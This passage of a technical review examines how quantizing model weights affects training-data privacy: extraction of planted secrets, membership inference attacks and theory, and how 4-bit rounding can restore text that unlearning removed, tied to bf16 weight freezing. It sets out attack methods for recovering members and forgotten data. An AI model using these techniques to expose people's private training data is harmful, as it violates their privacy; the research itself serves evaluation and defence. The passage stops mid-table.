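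The results of the likelihood ratio attack also depended on the comparison set. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it identified 83% to 100% of the planted emails in the AWQ copy when compared with synthetic text, but none when compared with unseen Enron emails. It also identified none in the bf16 model, which could reproduce more than a quarter of the secrets word for word. The researchers used only one comparison model for this attack, where many are usually used, so it probably found none because the test was weak.

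### Real personal data

Real personal details usually appear in training data only a few times. Kapelinski and Kreutz therefore also searched the Enron training emails for 100 details, such as email addresses and phone numbers, that each occurred at most three times. They prompted the models with the text before each detail. As a control, they did the same with 100 similar details from emails not used in training, because a model can sometimes guess an address from a person's name.

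| Model | Details | bf16 | Q5_K_M | Q4_K_M | AWQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | In training data | 5% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| | Unseen | 3% | 3% | 3% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | In training data | 10% | 9% | 5% | 4% |
| | Unseen | 5% | 4% | 4% | 3% |

The real details leaked much less often than the planted secrets, and about half or more of the apparent leakage also occurred with unseen details. These numbers are too small to support the researchers' conclusion that AWQ's protection carries over to real data. With 100 details in each group, even the largest gap, between 10% and 5%, could easily be chance. AWQ and Q4_K_M also have the same 1-point gap at 7 billion weights.

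Individual leaks can be serious even when the average rate is low. Carlini and colleagues trained small models on the mailboxes of individual Enron employees, then tested whether the models leaked ten credit card and social security numbers that the employees had written in their emails. Their search algorithm recovered three of the ten.

### Larger models and the bf16 checkpoint

AWQ's protection weakened as models grew. The leak rate with AWQ rose from 0% to 3% from the smaller to the larger Llama model, and from 0% to 5% and then 6% across the three Qwen models. In the 7-billion-weight model, AWQ changed 58% of first choices at the start of a secret, compared with 78% in Llama-3.2-1B. Kapelinski and Kreutz suggest that this is because a fixed amount of calibration text covers less of what a larger model can do. Larger models may also tolerate rounding better, as many capability tests suggest.

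The study also reports that leakage from Q4_K_M grows quickly with model size, from 4% to 16% to 24%, but this sequence combines two Llama models with a Qwen model. Among the Qwen models alone, the rates were 23%, 14% and 24%, with no clear trend. The study included no model above 7 billion weights, so it offers little guidance on how much leakage to expect from larger models at 4 bits.

One result contradicts the proposed mechanism. In Llama-3.2-3B, AWQ changed the most likely token at 90% of the positions in the template's fixed wording, where the original model had given its top token a probability of 99.999%. At that probability, almost none of the top tokens should change, and almost none did in the 1-billion- and 7-billion-weight models. The researchers have no explanation. The test of secrets doesn't detect this damage because the prompt supplies the template's wording up to the reference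 number.

All the extraction rates are also for an attacker who can only send prompts and doesn't adapt to the quantization method. Someone who downloads the 4-bit file could search for secrets that rank high but not first.

Quantization also leaves the original bf16 checkpoint unchanged. In bf16, Llama-3.2-1B could still reproduce 27% of the planted secrets, and the merged LoRA models could reproduce 23% to 28%. A company that shares the bf16 checkpoint alongside an AWQ copy, or later switches to bf16 for better quality, loses whatever protection the 4-bit copy provided.

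## Membership inference: theory and experiments

Even if a quantized model no longer outputs a customer's email, an attacker might still be able to infer that the email was in its training data. A simple theoretical argument gives an upper bound on how much a quantized copy can reveal about which data was used in training, and experiments show how much of that information existing attacks can use.

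### Why rounding alone adds no information

The argument has three premises:

1. A membership inference attack is any rule that takes a model's weights and a record and answers "member" or "non-member".
2. The quantization software computes the rounded weights from the original weights alone.
3. Anyone who has the original weights can run the same software.

Suppose an attack on the quantized weights identifies 40% of the training records at a false-positive rate of 1%. Someone with the original weights can quantize them and then run the same attack, which will give the same answer for every record. If Q is the quantizer and A the attack on the quantized weights, then

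A′(weights, record) = A(Q(weights), record)

is an attack on the original weights with exactly the same error rates. The best attack on the quantized weights therefore can't beat the best attack on the original weights.

Round-to-nearest and NF4 satisfy the second premise. AWQ and GPTQ effectively satisfy it too if the calibration text is public and unrelated to the private training data, because the text then carries no information about who was in that data. A distilled model needs a separate argument because it is itself trained, to imitate another model's outputs.

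The argument sets a ceiling but doesn't show that quantization protects anyone. An 8-bit copy may preserve everything an attacker needs.

### Limits of the argument

The ceiling applies to the best possible attack, which may be one nobody knows how to build. A particular attack can work better on the quantized copy than on the original if rounding enlarges the difference the attack measures.

The ceiling also assumes that the attacker on the original model has its weights, but many attackers see only a model's outputs. Suppose the original model gives the tokens of one member and one non-member the same average probability, 0.90, while the quantized copy gives them 0.88 and 0.80. An attacker who sees only these probabilities can tell the two records apart using the quantized copy but not the original. The original weights already contained this information, and anyone who had them could have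 exposed it by quantizing them, but someone who can only query the original can't.

The second premise fails if the model is calibrated on private text, because the rounded weights depend on that text as well as on the original weights. If a hospital calibrates a model on patient notes that were not in the training data, the published file may reveal something about those notes. If the notes were in the training data, the file may reveal more about them than the original weights did. AWQ uses little information from the calibration text, so it probably leaks little, but the argument no longer rules out a leak.

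As with extraction, a quantized copy protects nobody if the full-precision weights are public. Quantization may protect training data only when those weights stay private, such as when the owner of a private fine-tuned model releases just the quantized version.

### An indicator for ranking quantization methods

The ceiling doesn't show which quantization methods leak less than others. Testing them with known attacks gives only a partial answer, because a stronger attack may appear later. *Fundamental Limits of Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (2023) therefore introduced a measure based on the best possible attack, called membership inference security. With equal numbers of members and non-members, and equal weight on both kinds of error, it is

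security = 2 − 2 × (accuracy of the best attack).

If the best attack only guesses, its accuracy is 50% and the security is 1. If it is always right, the security is 0.

Calculating this directly takes a great deal of computation, so *An Indicator of Membership Inference Security in Post-Training Quantized Models* (Aubinais, Formont and colleagues, 2025) derives an indicator that requires less. The derivation starts from the fact that a quantized model can take only a finite number of forms, because each weight has only a few possible values. Training in effect selects one of these candidates according to its loss on the training records. If the selection hardly depends on which records the developer used, the selected model reveals little about them.

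Suppose the better of two candidates has an average loss 0.10 lower across the whole population, and the difference between their losses on individual records has a standard deviation of 1. Over 1,000 training records, the average difference has a standard error of about 0.03, so the better candidate almost always wins. If the gap were only 0.01, the worse candidate would win more than a third of the time, depending on which records were in the sample, so the winner would carry information about those records.

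The indicator compares every candidate *k* with the best one:

*r* = ½ × the minimum over *k* of (gap*ₖ* / spread*ₖ*)²,

where gap*ₖ* is the difference in average loss and spread*ₖ* is the standard deviation of that difference across records. In the example, *r* is 0.005 with the larger gap and 0.00005 with the smaller. Under the theorem's assumptions, as the number of training records *n* grows, the shortfall from perfect security shrinks at least about as fast as e^(−*nr*). A higher *r* therefore indicates better security. Finer quantization tends to lower it, because extra levels create more candidates with nearly equal losses.

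Even a 1-bit model with *d* weights has 2*ᵈ* candidates, too many to list, so Aubinais and colleagues save copies of the model during training, quantize each one, and measure its loss on held-out records. They apply the formula to these copies and average the result over several training runs.

The ranking was checked directly by training 300 small classifiers on artificial data, then training another network to guess membership from their weights. The indicator and this direct method ranked the quantizers similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean identical order. The 4-bit and 5-bit versions were the least secure, and a 1.58-bit version that set 90% of the weights to zero was the most secure. The indicator's ranking became stable after about 15 training runs, compared with 150 for the direct method, so using the indicator cut the computing time from about ten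 hours to one.

The indicator also predicted attack results on language models. Aubinais and colleagues fine-tuned several models on descriptions of molecules and quantized them with methods including GPTQ and bitsandbytes. For Llama 3 8B, the rank correlation between the indicator and the AUC of one of the stronger attacks was −0.87, so models whose quantizers had a higher indicator were generally harder to attack.

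The theory applies only loosely to ordinary rounding. The proof assumes that the released model has the lowest training loss of any quantized candidate, but post-training quantization rounds a finished model and may produce one with a higher loss. The theorem also gives only an upper limit on leakage, so a higher *r* doesn't guarantee a safer model. The indicator is useful for comparing quantizers, but it doesn't show that any of them is private.

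None of the quantizers combined high security with full performance. In small networks trained to classify molecules, for example as toxic or not, quantization to 2 bits or more preserved performance but did not improve privacy. Quantization to 1.58 bits improved privacy but lowered the classification score by about 10%.

### Experiments on image classifiers

Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Bits for Privacy*, measured the same trade-off with LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack. They trained image classifiers on half of the training pictures in each of three standard datasets and used the other half as non-members. They then rounded the weights to 4, 2 and 1.58 bits with the post-training methods AdaRound, BRECQ and OBC. For the attack, they trained 64 comparison models (shadow models), each on a different half of the pictures.

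At 4 bits, accuracy and leakage both stayed close to their full-precision levels. Leakage fell sharply only at lower precision. The table shows the AdaRound results for CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 categories.

| Precision | Training pictures identified at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Full precision | 37.7% |
| 2 bits | 22.0% |
| 1.58 bits | 0.31% |

Given 25,000 training pictures and 25,000 others, the attack on the full-precision model would correctly identify about 9,400 of the training pictures and wrongly flag 25 of the others. At 1.58 bits, it would correctly identify about 78, still three times as many as guessing would. Quantizing to 1.58 bits also lowered the model's accuracy from 70.2% to 62.4%. BRECQ kept 67.6% accuracy at 1.58 bits, but over 100 runs its models fell into two clusters, one of which leaked much more than the other, so a developer who quantizes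 a model only once could get either kind.

Accuracy fell more on TinyImageNet, which has 200 categories: 1.58-bit AdaRound cut it from 58% to 33%. Keeping only the last layer at 8 bits recovered most of this loss. It also increased leakage, but the resulting model was still more accurate and less leaky than an ordinary 2-bit one.

Quantization appeared more protective when tested with a weaker attack. On TinyImageNet at 2 bits, a version of LiRA that needs less compute, and uses only shadow models that never saw the target picture, identified almost no members. The full version identified 13.1% of members with OBC and 9.8% with AdaRound.

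Even the full version may have underestimated the risk. Zhang and colleagues describe quantizing the target model but not the shadow models. LiRA uses shadow models to estimate the target's outputs, so its estimates may be wrong for a 1.58-bit target if the shadow models were full-precision. An attacker who knew the format could quantize the shadow models the same way. The researchers also calibrated each quantized model on 1,024 of its own training pictures, which breaks the second premise of the theoretical argument, and they did not report leakage for those pictures separately.

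A broader study, *Revisiting Privacy Risks in Quantized Deep Neural Networks* (Fu, Li and Wang, 2026), tested eight attacks on models quantized with six methods, three of which involve further training. Two of the attacks used the model's internal values as well as its outputs. On a ResNet-18 classifier trained on CIFAR-100, the strongest attack correctly classified 89.0% of examples as members or non-members at full precision. At 4 bits, its accuracy was between 83.9% and 88.5% with five of the methods and 78.5% with the sixth. At 2 bits, most results were close to 50%, but some models had lost nearly all their classification accuracy on CIFAR-100.

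At 4 bits, most attacks on a second network, MobileNetV2, scored below 60%. Fu and colleagues traced the difference from ResNet-18 to the models' confidence. In ResNet-18, rounding left a clear gap between confidence on training pictures and on new ones, while in MobileNetV2 it narrowed that gap. They conclude that such shifts fully explain the effect of quantization on privacy, but they examined only two combinations of model and dataset. Their results show that the number of bits alone doesn't determine how much a model leaks.

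### Experiments on code models

In *How Quantization Impacts Privacy Risk on LLMs for Code?*, Haque, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested three families of language models, Pythia, CodeGen and GPT-Neo, whose training data included code from the Pile. They used 1,000 samples from the training data and 1,000 from outside it. Because they attacked existing models, they could not train matching shadow models as Zhang and colleagues did.

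The experiments used four attacks. One uses the model's loss on the sample, and another is Min-K%. The zlib attack also accounts for how much the sample can be compressed, because repetitive code is easy to predict even for a model that has never seen it. For a similar reason, the reference attack subtracts the loss of a different language model.

At 8 bits, the attacks' AUC fell by no more than 0.2%. For the 160-million-weight Pythia model, the reference attack's AUC fell from 0.640 to 0.638. The reduction would make no practical difference to an attacker, though Haque and colleagues call it significant, which is true statistically.

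At 4 bits, the largest fall for Pythia was in the 410-million-weight model, where the reference attack's AUC dropped from 0.671 to 0.604. That is a 10% fall in AUC, but because guessing scores 0.5, it removes 39% of the attack's advantage over guessing. In Sasi's experiments, NF4 cut the same model's verbatim recitation by nearly three quarters. The two studies used different samples, but together they suggest that quantization can remove much of a model's verbatim recitation while membership remains detectable. The reference attack's AUC fell by only 2.4% on the largest Pythia model that Haque and colleagues tested, which has 1.4 billion weights.

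The quality of the models' code also declined. Haque and colleagues measured it with CodeBLEU, which compares generated code with a correct version.

| Quantization of the Pythia models | Average fall in CodeBLEU | Average fall in AUC, zlib attack |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, bitsandbytes | 0.07% | 0.04% |
| 4-bit, bitsandbytes | 3.15% | 1.1% |
| 8-bit, PyTorch dynamic | 9.6% | 8.8% |

PyTorch's dynamic method, which also rounds the numbers passing between layers, damaged the model more at 8 bits than bitsandbytes did at 4. As in the Pythia extraction tests, the drop in privacy risk was more closely related to the damage to the model than to the number of bits.

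Haque and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.935 between code quality and the success of the zlib attack, and interpret it as a trade-off between usefulness and privacy. But the correlation was 0.996 among the unquantized models alone. Larger models write better code and are easier to attack, which would produce this pattern without any quantization.

### Attacks that combine several versions of one model

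All of these experiments compare attacks on one model at a time. *CompLeak* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who can query both the original model and a compressed copy. Compression can change a model's outputs more for training records than for new ones, so the change can reveal membership.

The attacker trains a shadow model on data similar to the target's and compresses it in the same way as the target. The attacker then records the output probabilities of the original and compressed shadow models for known members and non-members of the shadow model's training data, and trains a classifier to recognize which pairs of outputs belong to members. The attacker then applies this classifier to the outputs of the target's original and compressed versions.

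The table shows the highest AUC any tested attack reached in each setting. VGG16 classified pictures, while BERT and GPT-2, two older language models fine-tuned for the task, rated the sentiment of movie reviews.

| Model | How the 8-bit copy was made | Original alone | Copy alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Quantization-aware training | 0.737 | 0.729 | 0.983 |
| BERT | Post-training quantization | 0.887 | 0.685 | 0.852 |
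| GPT-2 | Post-training quantization | 0.857 | 0.845 | 0.845 |

For VGG16, the quantized copy alone leaked about as much membership information as the original. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the best attack on the original identified 3.4% of members, while the attack on both models together identified 81%. For the two language models, adding the quantized copy did not improve on the best attack on the original.

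The most likely reason is that VGG16's copy was trained further on the original training data, so its weights could contain information about members that the original weights did not. A pruning experiment supports this explanation. When Li and colleagues retrained a pruned model on only 10% of the training data, an attack on that model had an AUC of 0.662 for the records used in retraining and 0.596 for the rest. To test whether any second model would help as much as a compressed one, they also paired the original with separately trained models of the same design. This gave at most 72.7% accuracy, compared with 91.1% for the quantized copy.

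The comparison in the table is imperfect because the language models differ from VGG16 in design and task as well as in quantization method. Applying post-training quantization to VGG16 would have isolated the effect of retraining.

A theorem in *From Multiplicity to Vulnerability* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) helps reconcile these results with the studies that found a fall in leakage. It states that access to an additional model can never make the best attack worse, because the attacker can ignore the extra outputs. The theorem concerns models that a developer trains separately for different tasks on one dataset, but the same reasoning applies to compressed copies.

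Combined with the function-of-the-original argument, the theorem gives different limits for different attackers:

- **With the weights**, and with rounding that used only the weights, the best attack on the quantized copy can't beat the best attack on the original. Having both adds nothing, because the attacker could have made the copy.
- **With outputs only**, the best attack on both versions is at least as good as the best attack on either one. It can be better, because the attacker can't make the copy.
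- **With retraining on private data**, the copy can add information even for an attacker who has the original weights.

Even if a quantized copy leaks less than the original, releasing both can therefore leak more than releasing the original alone. In the BERT experiment, the attack on both models did worse than the best attack on the original. This is consistent with the theorem and shows only that the attack on both models was not the best possible one.

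How much a second model adds depends on how similar its leaks are to those of the first. For two models that leak equally, Huang and colleagues' formula for the amplification of the risk reduces to

2 / (1 + ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between their leaks. The factor is 2 if the leaks are unrelated, 1.33 if the correlation is 0.5, and 1 if they are identical. An 8-bit copy made by post-training rounding usually behaves almost exactly like the original, so it should add little.

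Publishing several quantized copies can also weaken the protection gained by keeping the original private. In the four-weight example, round-to-nearest stores 0.031 as the integer 2, so the original weight must lie between 0.0257 and 0.0429. The Q4_1 format, which uses different levels, would place it between 0.0230 and 0.0359. Someone with both files knows that it lies between 0.0257 and 0.0359, a narrower range than either file gives. More copies bring the attacker closer to the original weights, but they can't reveal more about membership than those weights would.

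Li and colleagues tested a related case, in which the attacker could query eight compressed copies of VGG16 but not the original. Only one copy was quantized, and the others were made by pruning or by grouping similar weights. The attack reached an AUC of 0.806, compared with 0.738 for a single-copy attack in the same tests. Li and colleagues instead compare it with an earlier, weaker single-copy attack that reached 0.664, which makes the gain from combining copies look about twice as large.

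### From image classifiers to language models

The image experiments are unusually favourable to membership inference. Zhang and colleagues trained their classifiers for 100 passes through the data, and one of Li and colleagues' classifiers was right about every training picture but only 69% of new ones. Large language models are usually trained on most of their pretraining text only a few times, so their loss on it differs much less from their loss on new text. Li and colleagues therefore expect their attack to fail on large generative models.

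Simple membership inference attacks often remain weak even after fine-tuning, which should make membership easier to detect because it repeats a smaller dataset. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports AUCs of only about 0.56 to 0.59 for several common attacks, including Min-K%. When an attack starts this close to chance, an experiment can't show that quantization gives much protection, because the AUC has little room to fall.

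Stronger attacks find more. Aubinais and colleagues averaged results across their quantized copies of two fine-tuned language models.

| Model | AUC using the model's loss alone | AUC using reference models |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 7B | 0.547 | 0.692 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.536 | 0.686 |

The reference models came from other training runs on the same kind of data. An outsider would need suitable data and computing power to train similar models. A near-chance result from a simple attack is therefore weak evidence that a fine-tuned model is private.

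The comparison text matters as much as the attack, as Kapelinski and Kreutz's contradictory results for one AWQ copy showed. Haque and colleagues removed outside samples that overlapped with the training data, which prevents mislabelling but may leave unusually distinctive code. Some of their AUC could come from that distinctiveness rather than memorization. Since the samples are the same at every precision, the change in AUC after quantization is more informative than the AUC itself.

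The finding that 8-bit quantization changes little is the most likely to carry over from image classifiers to language models, because it barely alters the outputs of either. The large privacy gains at 2 bits and below are less relevant, because language models can lose much of their reasoning ability at 3 bits, whereas some image classifiers remained useful at 1.58 bits after post-training quantization. At 4 bits, where most people run language models, the measured effect ranges from almost nothing to a substantial fall, depending on the model and the method.

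## Unlearned text that returns after quantization

In the planted-record experiments, 4-bit rounding often stopped a model from reciting text it had recently learned. But if a developer has recently trained a model to forget text, rounding can undo that training and bring the text back.

### How unlearning changes a model

A publisher might demand that a developer remove its novels from a finished model, or a customer might ask for the deletion of personal data, as some laws allow. The surest method is to retrain the model from scratch without that data, but this usually costs too much. Unlearning instead trains the existing model a little further to try to make it behave like one retrained without the data. The forget set is the data to be removed, and the retain set is the data whose knowledge the model should keep.

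Most methods adjust the weights to minimize

forget loss + α × retain loss,

where α sets the balance between forgetting and keeping. One common forget loss is gradient ascent (GA), which runs ordinary training in reverse and lowers the probability of the text in the forget set. Nothing limits how far it goes, so on its own it can ruin the model. Negative preference optimization (NPO) compares the model with its original version and pushes less hard once a passage has become much less likely than it was. For the retain loss, developers either train normally on the retain set (GDR) or penalize the model for departing from its original predictions there (KLR).

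The retain loss discourages large changes to the weights, and developers also use low learning rates to avoid damaging the model. The standard rate in MUSE, a widely used unlearning benchmark, is 0.00001. Meta trained Llama 3 8B with a peak rate of 0.0003, thirty times as high.

### The return of forgotten text at 4 bits

In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether quantization undoes unlearning. They used six methods: gradient ascent (GA) and negative preference optimization (NPO), each alone, with gradient descent on the retain set (GDR), and with KL-divergence regularization on the retain set (KLR). The forget sets, BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels, came from the MUSE benchmark. The retain set for the novels was a Harry Potter fan wiki.

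The verbatim score in MUSE measures how much the model's continuation of a forget-set passage overlaps with the real one, on a scale from 0 to 100. It counts partial matches, unlike the exact-match tests used on Pythia. The table shows the scores before and after round-to-nearest quantization to 4 bits.

| Model | Novels, full precision | Novels, 4-bit | News, full precision | News, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
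| Original | 99.8 | 85.3 | 58.4 | 34.2 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 14.3 | 13.6 | 20.8 | 18.5 |
| GA+GDR | 0.0 | 17.9 | 0.0 | 25.0 |
| GA+KLR | 13.0 | 75.6 | 14.1 | 33.8 |
| NPO+GDR | 0.4 | 66.0 | 0.3 | 33.2 |
| NPO+KLR | 12.4 | 70.9 | 16.6 | 34.1 |

On the novels, the GA+KLR model's score was 13% of the original model's at full precision and 89% of the quantized original's at 4 bits. Zhang and colleagues report that models unlearned with a retain loss kept, at full precision, an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, and that this rose to 83% at 4 bits.

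The 89% is relative to the quantized original, which had itself lost some of the text, and 75.6 is only 76% of the full-precision original's score. A later table in the same paper gives higher full-precision scores for three of the methods, including 23.8 for GA+KLR, though the 4-bit scores are the same in both tables. A model that had never seen the novels scored 14.3, because any plausible continuation shares some words with the real one, so the 13% does not mean that part of the novels survived unlearning. Three of the four 4-bit scores on the novels are far above 14.3.

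Quantization also reversed most of the damage unlearning did to other knowledge. On the news data, GA+KLR had reduced the score on questions about the retain set from 55.2 to 23.1. Quantizing to 4 bits raised it to 45.8, close to the 48.2 of the quantized original model. This suggests that rounding undid the unlearning as a whole. GA without a retain loss still scored zero on the forget set at 4 bits, but it also scored zero on the retain set, so it had destroyed the model.

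At 8 bits, the scores barely changed. On the news data, 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ brought back about as much text as round-to-nearest did.

Since rounding the weights can't add information about the training data, the full-precision unlearned models must still have contained the text. After unlearning, the usual tests no longer detected it, but anyone with the full-precision weights could recover it by quantizing them.

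### The step-size explanation

According to Zhang and colleagues, the text returns because the changes unlearning makes to the weights are small compared with the quantization step. In the four-weight example, where the step is 0.0171, a weight that unlearning moves from 0.0310 to 0.0311 keeps the same stored integer.

A change of 0.0001 alters the stored integer only if the weight started within 0.0001 of a boundary. If weights are spread evenly between the boundaries, about 0.6% of them (0.0001 / 0.0171) are that close. The other 99.4% are stored as the same integers as if the developer had quantized the original model. At 8 bits, the step in this block would be 0.00094, and about 11% of the integers would change.

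Other papers report weight changes of this size. *QUAIL* (Mishra and Mehreen, 2026) applied GA+GDR to Llama 2 7B with the MUSE news data and found that the weights moved by 0.00003 on average. After 4-bit rounding, at least 99.9% of the weights had the same value as in the quantized original. The paper used a single step size for a whole matrix or even the whole model, so its steps were much coarser than those of most 4-bit formats. *Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) estimated that the changes from several unlearning methods were 47 to 828 times smaller than the narrowest gap between NF4 levels.

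### Why small changes should survive

The explanation leaves out what happens to the 0.6% of weights that do cross a boundary. Each jumps by a full step of 0.0171, which is 171 times the original change. The average change across all the weights is therefore

0.0058 × 0.0171 = 0.0001,

the same as before rounding.

A layer's output depends on sums over many weights, so the average matters more than the fate of any one weight. Suppose an output adds up 4,096 weights, each multiplied by an input of 1, and unlearning lowers every weight by 0.0001. At full precision the sum falls by 0.41. After rounding, about 24 of the weights drop by a full step, and 24 × 0.0171 is also 0.41. The number that cross varies by chance, with a variance per weight of

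step × change − change².

For 4,096 weights this gives a standard deviation of about 0.08, so the quantized sum still falls by roughly the right amount. With more weights, the random part shrinks relative to the total.

A model can therefore keep its unlearning even when more than 99% of its stored integers match those of the quantized original model. This happened in one of Sadhu and colleagues' baselines, which used NPO to make Llama-3.1-8B forget hazardous biology. The model's accuracy on multiple-choice biology questions from the WMDP benchmark fell from 76.3% to 44.3% after unlearning, and NF4 quantization lowered it further, to 42.3%. The model kept most of its general knowledge.

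The calculation assumes that the changed weights are spread evenly between the boundaries. If they are all far from any boundary, none of them cross one, and quantization erases the unlearning.

### Weights that bf16 storage freezes

Yuan and Yuan (2026), in *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization*, found that widely used unlearning software produces such a pattern by accident. The software stores the weights in bf16 throughout training and rounds every weight to the nearest bf16 value after each update. Because the updates are small, most weights round back to their previous values.

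The bf16 format has 128 evenly spaced values between each power of two and the next, so larger weights have wider gaps between neighbouring values. An update changes a weight only if it is larger than about half the gap. At a learning rate of 0.00001, a typical update early in training is about 0.00001.

| Size of the weight | Gap between bf16 values | Half a gap | Effect of an update of 0.00001 |
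|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0020 to 0.0039 | 0.000015 | 0.000008 | The weight moves |
| 0.0039 to 0.0078 | 0.000031 | 0.000015 | No change |
| 0.0156 to 0.0313 | 0.000122 | 0.000061 | No change |

The software discards each small update separately, so the updates never accumulate. A weight of 0.031 could receive 500 updates of 0.00001 in the same direction and remain unchanged, although together they should have moved it by 0.005.

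Unlearning can change only weights with magnitudes below about 0.0039, and it can't push them past that size because the gap between representable values doubles there. In a block with a quantization step of 0.0171, all weights between −0.0086 and 0.0086 round to zero. Every weight that unlearning changed was in this range both before and after, so it rounds to zero in both cases. The larger weights did not change, so the quantized unlearned block is identical to the quantized original.

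Yuan and Yuan ran the code that Zhang and colleagues had published and found that it left 83% of the weights unchanged. Mishra and Mehreen had independently found that unlearning left 82.98% of their weights unchanged, but they attributed this to the small size of the updates. With another popular package, open-unlearning, 88% to 95% stayed the same. Of the seven public code repositories that Yuan and Yuan examined, five keep no 32-bit copy of the weights by default on a single graphics card. Open-unlearning does keep one when it runs on several cards, so the same experiment can give different results on different hardware.

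### The matched experiment

To test whether frozen weights cause the text to return, Yuan and Yuan changed only how the software rounds the weights after each update. They replaced round-to-nearest with stochastic rounding, which chooses randomly between the two neighbouring bf16 values and favours the closer one. If a weight of 0.031 receives an update of 0.00001, it has an 8% chance of moving to the next value, 0.000122 away. Over 100 such updates it moves about eight times, for a total of 0.001, the sum of the updates.

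They applied NPO+GDR to Llama 2 7B for ten passes through the MUSE news data and repeated each experiment with three random seeds. All the unlearned models had a verbatim score of 0 at full precision.

| Weight storage during unlearning | Weights changed | Score after FP4 | Score after GPTQ, one scale per row | Score after NF4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bf16, round-to-nearest | 17% | 30.21 | 19.01 | 1.40 |
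| The same, with the optimizer's running averages in 32 bits | 17% | 28.92 | 21.86 | 1.56 |
| bf16, stochastic rounding | 92% | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| 32-bit weights | 100% | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.10 |

Stochastic rounding cut the score after FP4 quantization from 30.21 to 0.09. Storing the optimizer's running averages at higher precision made no difference, because the updates disappear only when the software writes them into the weights.

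The results also depend on how wide a range of weights each format rounds to zero or nearly zero. The bitsandbytes version of FP4 has a large gap in its levels near zero. If a block's largest weight is 0.120, every weight between −0.0103 and 0.0103 becomes zero or ±0.0006. NF4's levels are more closely spaced there, and quantizing to NF4 brought back little text at this learning rate.

### Models stopped earlier

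A score of 0 is suspiciously low, since a model retrained without the news articles scored 20. Unlearning had removed more from the models in this experiment than it should have, which might have made some of them harder to restore. Yuan and Yuan therefore also stopped training when membership inference with Min-K% gave about the same result as on the retrained model.

FP4 quantization raised the average score of the early-stopped models trained with round-to-nearest from 9.1 to 34.0. The score rose only from 10.8 to 12.8 for models trained with stochastic rounding, and from 12.7 to 14.8 for those trained with 32-bit weights. Membership also became detectable again in the round-to-nearest models. On MUSE's privacy scale, where 0 matches the retrained model and −100 means almost complete leakage, FP4 moved them from +5 to −99.8. The models trained with stochastic rounding moved from −10 to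 −26.

Because the result at a single stopping point could be due to chance, the researchers trained everything again and tested five neighbouring points for each seed. After quantization, the score rose by 20 to 27 points in all 15 round-to-nearest models and by 0.4 to 4.2 points in all 15 stochastic ones. Among models with nearly equal scores before quantization, the average rises were 25.1 and 2.2 points. The 15 results for each kind of model are not independent because they come from only three seeds, but the difference is consistent and very large.

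### How much frozen weights explain

Stochastic rounding also increases the total change to the weights. At the early stopping points, the change was 79% larger than with round-to-nearest, so its size might have protected the unlearning as much as its location did. The 32-bit models are a better comparison because their changes were only 25% larger, and they resisted FP4 equally well.

To test separately whether it matters which weights change, the researchers trained a 1-billion-weight model entirely in 32 bits and let only about 9% of its weights change. Quantizing the model to FP4 raised its score on the unlearned text by 26 percentage points when these were the weights closest to zero, but lowered it by about 1 point when they were the largest weights or chosen at random. Confining the changes to weights near zero is therefore enough to make unlearning fragile, even without bf16.

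In the 7-billion-weight model, the location of the weight changes explained only part of the effect. A 32-bit version that changed only the small weights scored about the same as the bf16 model after GPTQ (18.9), but only 8.0 after FP4, compared with the bf16 model's 30.2. Doubling the learning rate to 0.00002 almost eliminated the return of the text under FP4, while halving it caused the text to return under NF4 as well. These three tests used a single seed.

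The format can matter as much as the storage. GPTQ changed the verbatim score of an early-stopped round-to-nearest model by at most 2.1 points when each group of 64, 128 or 256 weights had its own scale, but raised it by 10.1 points when each whole row had a single scale. AWQ and GPTQ usually use groups of 128, which suggests that ordinary files in these formats may restore little text. Zhang and colleagues found a strong return with both methods, but they did not publish their group sizes, so it is hard to tell whether the results conflict. A low verbatim score doesn't rule out a privacy problem. With groups of 256, the verbatim score rose by only 1.9 points, but the privacy score moved from +27 to −51.

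Stochastic rounding reduced the leak by only 30% to 50% under very coarse round-to-nearest quantization with large groups. It also makes unlearning stronger at a given learning rate. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, GA-style unlearning with stochastic rounding removed the forget set completely but left a score of only 26% on the retain set, and quantizing to FP4 lowered that score to 6%. Developers who adopt stochastic rounding therefore have to choose the learning rate and stopping point again.

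Frozen weights had different effects in other models. In Llama-3.1-8B, FP4 raised the probability of the forgotten answers from 14% to 36% after NPO. When the software used stochastic rounding, the probability rose from 2.9% to 3.6%. In Qwen3.8-27B, the researchers updated only 4 of the 64 layers, and the frozen weights prevented most of the unlearning, so quantization had little to undo. Quantization also caused no severe return of hazardous cybersecurity knowledge in a model trained to forget it. About 80% of the weights in that model's trained layers were below 0.0039, so bf16 froze relatively few of them.

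Developers can check for this problem by counting how many trained weights have changed. In 67 models trained on TOFU, a benchmark of facts about invented authors, Yuan and Yuan flagged every model in which no more than 40% had changed. This rule caught all 25 models whose scores rose by at least 5 points after FP4 quantization and wrongly flagged 5 others. Many of the models came from the same training runs, so the rule may be less accurate elsewhere.

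### Attempts to make unlearning survive

One remedy is to change the storage format. The others try to make larger changes to the weights or include rounding in training. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate and updated only the parts of the model most involved in predicting the forget set. Mishra and Mehreen required the model's outputs to change by a minimum amount. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) used LoRA. Sadhu and colleagues set a minimum change for each weight in selected layers.

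In the table, each arrow shows how 4-bit quantization changed the score on the forget set. The first four rows use the verbatim score, and the last uses accuracy on biology questions, where random guessing would score 25%. In that row, the figures without the remedy are for the same method with no minimum change.

| Remedy | Test | Without the remedy | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher learning rate on selected parts | Novels, NPO+GDR | 3.2 → 66.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
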